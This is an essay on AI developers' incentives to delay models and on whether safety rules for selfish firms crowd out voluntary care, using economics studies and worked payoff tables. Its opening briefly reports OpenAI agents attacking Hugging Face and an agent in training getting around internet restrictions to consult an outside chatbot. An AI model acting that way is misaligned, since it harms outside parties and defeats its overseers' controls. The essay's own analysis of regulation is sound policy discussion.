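After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra followed within days.

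All of these decisions make sense for a selfish company. OpenAI could face large claims if its agents attacked someone else, and an agent that evades controls could also expose the company's own secrets. Customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions. And *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares, although it had not decided when.

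Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. If releasing the model carried a one-in-ten chance of an incident that cut this value by 5 per cent, the expected loss would be about $4.3 billion. A company that cared only about its shareholders would hold the model back unless it expected to gain more than that from the release. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it puts the public's interest ahead of its own, though they are good evidence that it takes such incidents seriously.

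### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's delays are harder to explain as a response to trouble, because Amodei said no incident had prompted the company to postpone its next training run. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company continued its smaller research projects.

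Security is one possible selfish motive. The company is using the time to protect its model weights, and anyone who stole them would have its main product. Mathur reports that the company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Any owner of something so valuable would want this work done. Its work to make models follow human intentions more reliably also benefits people outside the company, but customers will pay for reliability too.

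Fear of liability also gives Anthropic a reason to be careful. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models, and said it could not get insurance against the damages from a catastrophic AI incident. If it had to pay the claims itself, a selfish Anthropic would spend heavily on prevention, at least up to the point where the damages exceeded everything it owned.

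The share sale explains less. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it published on 26 October. The company listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to present a delay that way. The sale was over by the time Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure on 30 November.

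A bigger difficulty is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only the company knew the original starting date, and it alone will judge when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also released improved versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay.

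The cost to Anthropic could still be significant. Zvi reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the delay pushed all of this growth back by six weeks, each quarter's revenue would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. At the third quarter's level, that is roughly $2.6 billion in revenue and $290 million in profit. This estimate is rough, because existing models also bring in new customers and a small delay could matter much more if it made the company lose its lead.

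Holding back the Mythos model from February to June was probably a larger sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is again the company's own account, and Anthropic also had a self-interested reason to wait, because it would have faced large claims if criminals had used Mythos for hacking. thezvi concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and the evidence supports that view. The delays should make a rival somewhat more confident that Anthropic will be careful, but probably not 90 per cent confident.

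### Does competition for capital leave only profit-maximisers?

Some analysts doubt that any leading developer would slow down if doing so could give its rivals an advantage. One reason they might be right is that training frontier models takes more money than any founder has. Investors and cloud companies supply the money, and they prefer the developer that will earn them the most. A developer that gives up profit for safety then gets less computing power, loses researchers and falls behind. On this view, only firms that maximise profit stay at the frontier, whatever their founders wanted.

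How quickly a careful firm loses ground depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose two developers start out the same size, and the one that cares only about profit grows by 45 per cent a quarter. If caution reduces the other's growth to 40 per cent, the careful firm still has 43 per cent of their combined business after two years. If caution reduces its growth to 20 per cent, it has only 18 per cent. A firm whose safety commitment slows its growth slightly may therefore remain competitive for longer than it takes to develop a dangerous model, while one whose commitment slows its growth a lot may quickly fall behind.

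Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence on both sides. Wang and Soni report that the company told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a leading developer has to keep releasing them continuously. It also said that its safety work takes a lot of resources and that the returns are unclear. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails, and that it will not slow down alone.

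Five weeks later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay without waiting for its rivals. Together with OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra, this shows that leading developers sometimes slow down. They may still do so only when a delay would do their business little harm or when going ahead looks dangerous to it.

Investors have also been more tolerant than the argument suggests. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) complained that public shareholders would have no voice in how Anthropic is run. The company had warned them that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that it might not achieve its public purpose, but they still bought $81 billion of its shares. They may have thought its mission would make money, and Anthropic encouraged this view by saying it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. Either way, they gave the founders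 money without gaining the power to insist on profit.

That money gives the founders some freedom. At the end of June, before the share sale, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Zvi considers the company profitable on the measures that matter most. But he also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion over the twelve months to September. Anthropic can meet those bills if it keeps growing. A six-week pause should make little difference, but a pause of a year or two would be much harder to afford.

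## Do rules written for selfish firms make firms more selfish?

No law required Anthropic to delay its next model. If some developers are voluntarily careful, a rule that treats every developer as selfish might make them less so. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey made this argument about citizens in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). He thought that distrustful laws can destroy people's goodwill towards the state, including their willingness to obey when nobody is checking. Economists call it crowding out when rewards, penalties or distrustful rules weaken a moral motive.

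Frey still wants penalties, and he thinks a constitution should be strict enough to deter people who would exploit it. But he thinks it should also convey trust, and that referendums help because they involve citizens in decisions. Because harm grows faster than misconduct, a designer of rules might plan for firms that are worse than average. If Frey is right, doing so may also increase the number of such firms.

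Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, give two psychological reasons why rules can weaken people's own motivation. People who feel controlled come to see the control as their reason for acting and lose their own reasons. They may also feel that their good intentions go unrecognized under the rule. But people who see a rule as support may become more willing to do their part. Frey and colleagues think people's view of a rule depends mostly on whether they had a say in it. They also expect control to harm motivation more when the enforcer deals closely with the people it controls, and they warn that the harm can spread to matters the rule doesn't cover.

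If AI developers help write a safety law, they may resent it less, but they could also shape it to their own advantage.

### Taxes, late parents and nuclear waste

Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that the two motives add up, so a donor who is both generous and paid gives more. Experiments since then have mostly tested which view is right.

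Frey and colleagues' own evidence comes from Swiss tax returns from 1965, 1970 and 1978. About a third of Switzerland's 26 cantons gave citizens wide powers to decide matters themselves, and another third left decisions to elected representatives. After allowing for differences in income, tax rates, fines and audits, they found that the share of income taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average in the direct democracies and 4 points above it in the representative cantons.

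This fits the theory, but trust among a canton's citizens may lead them both to choose direct democracy and to pay their taxes. More audits went with less concealment, and in one of the two estimates this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so the figures don't rule out that audits work.

The best-known experiment took place at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres started fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) per child for being more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine, and lateness stayed high.

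Many people conclude that parents who used to feel guilty now felt they were buying extra childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini also argue that a penalty can change what people know. Parents had no agreement about what would happen if they were late, and they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Even a parent with no conscience would react the same way to learning this. California's cap of $1 million per violation could similarly reassure a frontier developer that had feared something worse.

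In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in online surveys. In their initial results, people expected to be late less often when there was a fine, the opposite of what happened in Haifa, and their moral view of lateness did not shift as the theory predicts. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what the parents in Haifa did, but they raise the question of how general the Haifa result is.

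In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee studied payments instead of fines by asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. According to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013), about half said yes, but only a quarter did when the question included a yearly payment worth six weeks' average salary. These too were survey answers. In a later choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced people's tendency to want nuclear power but refuse to live near the waste.

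Frey and Reto Jegen surveyed the research and called the evidence for crowding out "compelling", but some later results conflict with this. Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce (2022) ran a field test of whether payment makes people perform worse at tasks they enjoy, and their results cast doubt on the effect. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, combined 41 studies of contributors to free software and similar projects, and found no sign that money displaced enjoyment. Most of those studies are correlational, and people put off by payment might already have left the projects.

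Crowding out probably happens in some settings, but a designer can't assume it will. It also has to be large to make a strong rule increase cheating. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms are selfish and cheat when there is no rule. A rule stops a share *e* of selfish firms from cheating, but its distrustful tone turns *x* of the 80 careful firms selfish. The number of cheats is then (1 − *e*)(20 + *x*), which is more than 20 only if *x* is greater than 20*e*/(1 − *e*).

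| Share of selfish firms the rule stops | Careful firms that must turn selfish for the rule to backfire |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 2 |
| 50% | More than 20 |
| 75% | More than 60 |
| 90% | Impossible, as there are only 80 |

The rules to worry about are therefore the ones that insult everybody and stop hardly anyone.

### When customers stop checking

*Economizing on virtue* (Brennan and Hamlin, 1995) uses a model to examine whether institutions that need little virtue also erode it. Such institutions don't rely on people being good, because other motives, including self-interest, support the same result (Brennan and Hamlin, *Economising on virtue*, 2000). In the model, which *Mechanisms and dispositional choice* (2000) develops further, a person chooses a disposition, or settled way of behaving. She faces imperfect screening, which is meant to give opportunities to virtuous people, and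 imperfect sanctions, which punish bad behaviour.

Screening and sanctions can interfere with each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. A contract is worth 20 to an AI developer. Maintaining a careful culture costs a developer 3, whether or not it wins. A selfish developer doesn't pay this cost, and if it wins, it gains another 6 by cutting corners. The customer's checks pass a careful developer 90 per cent of the time and a selfish one 50 per cent.

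| Expected penalty for cutting corners | Customer's checks | Careful developer's payoff | Selfish developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thorough | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | Thorough | 15 | 11 |
| 4 | Relaxed | 15 | 19.8 |
| 8 | Relaxed | 15 | 18 |

As long as the customer checks thoroughly, a penalty of 4 increases the careful developer's advantage. But the customer may decide that the law now protects it and check less thoroughly, so that both kinds of developer pass 90 per cent of the time. The selfish developer then does better than the careful one, and still cuts corners when the penalty is 4. With a penalty of 8 it obeys, so the customer is safe, but no developer gains by paying for a careful culture. If inspectors later fell behind the technology and the expected penalty dropped to 2, developers would start cutting corners again, and few would have scruples about it.

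In a laboratory experiment by Bohnet and Frey, people likewise kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. A likely reason is that people with almost no legal protection choose their partners carefully, which rewards honesty, while those with some protection stop being careful before the law is strong enough to make up for it.

Customers in the example stop rewarding care, though nobody's view of right and wrong has changed. Similarly, the researchers who, according to Amodei, choose an employer for its safety practices might stop asking about those practices if every developer held the same government certificate.

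### Constraints that make virtue easier

Kogelmann, who had rejected the usual defences of the self-interest postulate in 2015, replied to Frey's side of the argument in 2023. He claimed that politics makes people knaves whether or not the constitution is built on trust. One form of knavery he discusses is pandering, where a politician backs a policy because voters wrongly believe it will give them what they want. He also claimed that constitutions with constraints cultivate virtue better than those without, so anyone who wants virtuous politicians should design constitutions for knaves.

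Competition affects AI developers in the way politics affects people in Kogelmann's argument. A firm that would like to be careful learns to rush because its rivals do, whether or not the law is written for selfish firms. Even a modest penalty can make it easier to act on a good motive, because a mildly altruistic firm then needs less confidence that its rival will be careful before it is careful itself. Kogelmann's argument is persuasive against leaving developers alone. It is less persuasive against Frey, who also wants to constrain politicians but would rely more on referendums and citizens' initiatives than on second chambers and checks and balances.

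In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1998), the philosopher Philip Pettit cares most about the order in which a designer uses different methods. He recommends starting by screening for people who are likely to behave well and using gentle constraints that remind them of their ethical reasons, then adding heavier penalties in steps if the gentle methods fail. Kogelmann complains that Pettit gives no clear example of how the steps would work. The communities Ostrom studied, which punished first offences lightly, are probably the best example.

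Escalating penalties are risky when a single breach can do great damage. If a first breach brings only a warning and a second brings a penalty of 5, a firm that gains 4 from each breach will break the rule once and then stop. If the breach is late paperwork, this does little harm, and the leniency keeps everyone's goodwill. But if each breach had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, letting five developers off with a warning each would mean accepting about a 5 per cent chance of a disaster. Pettit's approach suits missed deadlines and incomplete reports much better than the release of a dangerous model.

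Penalties also can't protect a rule from the people who are entitled to change it. Work on the "principled politician", such as a 2022 article by Schmitt, argues that even well-designed rules need people who won't rewrite them whenever that becomes convenient. Anthropic's board broke no rule when it approved a version of the scaling policy without the pause pledge. A legislature could weaken a safety statute just as lawfully. A designer can make amendments slow and public, but the people with the power to amend a rule still have to resist doing so for the wrong reasons.

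### Do companies have motives to crowd out?

Nearly all the experiments concern individuals. A company has no feelings that a rule could hurt, but its managers do, and *Corporate Governance for Crooks?* argues for "corporate virtue", drawing on Frey's work. Managers also answer to shareholders, though, who may ask why the company spends more on safety than the law requires. Before there was a law, managers could answer that nobody knew how much spending was enough.

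A legal duty can also change who inside the company handles a danger. Researchers who test a model because they are worried about it will probably follow up an odd result. If the legal department orders the test to satisfy a statute, the company may stop once it has something to file, even if it is no greedier than before.

The AI developer Anthropic dropped its pause pledge five months after California passed SB 53, but this is poor evidence that the law crowded out a voluntary commitment. The law didn't require pauses, so it didn't replace the pledge, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the change.

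### Five rules and two kinds of firm

A regulator who doesn't know whether a firm is selfish can wrongly assume that it is or wrongly assume that it isn't, and for some rules, one mistake does more harm than the other.

| Rule | Cost of trusting a selfish firm | Cost of distrusting a public-spirited firm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework written by the firm | The public relies on limits that the firm can move | The firm promises less, for fear of fines |
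| Incident reporting | Silence looks like safety | The firm that looks hardest for problems seems the most dangerous |
| Outside audit | An unsafe model gets a certificate | Staff prepare for the auditor instead of looking for problems |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who know of a danger keep quiet | Some spiteful complaints and leaked secrets |
| Power to block release | A disaster that no later fine can undo | Useful models arrive late, and the firm may leave the judgement to officials |

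When firms write their own safety frameworks, a selfish firm describes what it already does and sets limits it doesn't expect to reach, while a public-spirited firm uses its knowledge of its models to set limits that an official would not have thought of. Fining companies that break their own frameworks, the obvious defence against selfish firms, penalises firms that promise more. With a fine of $1 million per broken promise, a conscientious firm that accidentally misses 5 per cent of its tests expects to pay $1 million a year if it promises 20 tests and $200,000 if it promises 4. Legislators could avoid this by fining firms only for falling short of a legal minimum and leaving them free to promise more.

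A selfish firm reports incidents that outsiders would have discovered anyway, and may avoid keeping records that would reveal the rest, while a public-spirited firm also reports near misses so that others can learn from them. Suppose a firm loses 10 in fines and bad publicity when it reports an incident, and one hidden incident in five comes to light. A selfish firm will then report only if it would lose more than 50 by being caught. If it loses only 2 by reporting, a loss of just over 10 is enough. Lenience towards firms that report therefore helps with both kinds of firm. In American aviation, for example, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident.

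A selfish firm facing an audit has reason to look for a friendly auditor and allow as little access as possible. A public-spirited firm wants the auditor to find what its own staff have missed, but the staff may react badly to being watched. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) reports that surveillance reduced people's motivation most when they suspected it was there, for reasons left unstated, to evaluate them or because they weren't trusted. Their motivation rose when they were convinced it was there to help.

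Frey expects close contact to do the most damage, which matters for the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let into their offices. Assigning evaluators by lottery would still guard against a selfish firm. Researchers would have less reason to resent an evaluator who explained her purpose and discussed her findings with them.

Protecting whistleblowers is the easiest of the five to defend. A selfish firm threatens employees who might talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it, although the company said it had never done so. A public-spirited firm wants to hear bad news early and doesn't retaliate, so the protection hardly affects it.

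Paying whistleblowers is riskier than protecting them. *Tactics for Internal Compliance* (2020), a review of how organisations get employees to follow rules, warns that rewards can backfire with people who already accept the norm, because they may come to feel less responsible. But protection alone may not be enough for an employee who stands to lose a fortune in shares by reporting.

Mistakes on both sides are most harmful when the government has the power to block releases. A selfish firm facing this power will hide bad test results, split a large advance into small steps that escape review, or use the model only inside the company. A public-spirited firm would hold back a model it knew to be dangerous, and it gains from knowing that officials can stop its rivals, but it may also relax its own checks. Suppose a public-spirited firm's checks catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, a selfish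 firm's catch 10 per cent, and the government's independently catch 70 per cent. The table shows the share of dangerous models that get released.

| Firm | No power to block | Power to block, and firm keeps its checks | Power to block, and firm drops its checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-spirited | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Selfish | 90% | 27% | 30% |

If the public-spirited firm leaves the decision to the government, more of its dangerous models are released than if the government had no power to block them. Even if every public-spirited firm did this, the power would reduce the number of dangerous releases as long as more than one firm in seven was selfish. The true threshold is higher, because this estimate leaves out the harm from blocking safe models and from officials who abuse the power.

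Amodei thinks that complying with the law should not protect a developer from liability. That rule would help, because a firm that still has to pay for the harm its approved models cause has a reason to keep its own checks. If only half of the public-spirited firms dropped their checks, on average 18 per cent of these firms' dangerous models would get through instead of 20 per cent. The power would then prevent some dangerous releases even in an industry with no selfish firms.
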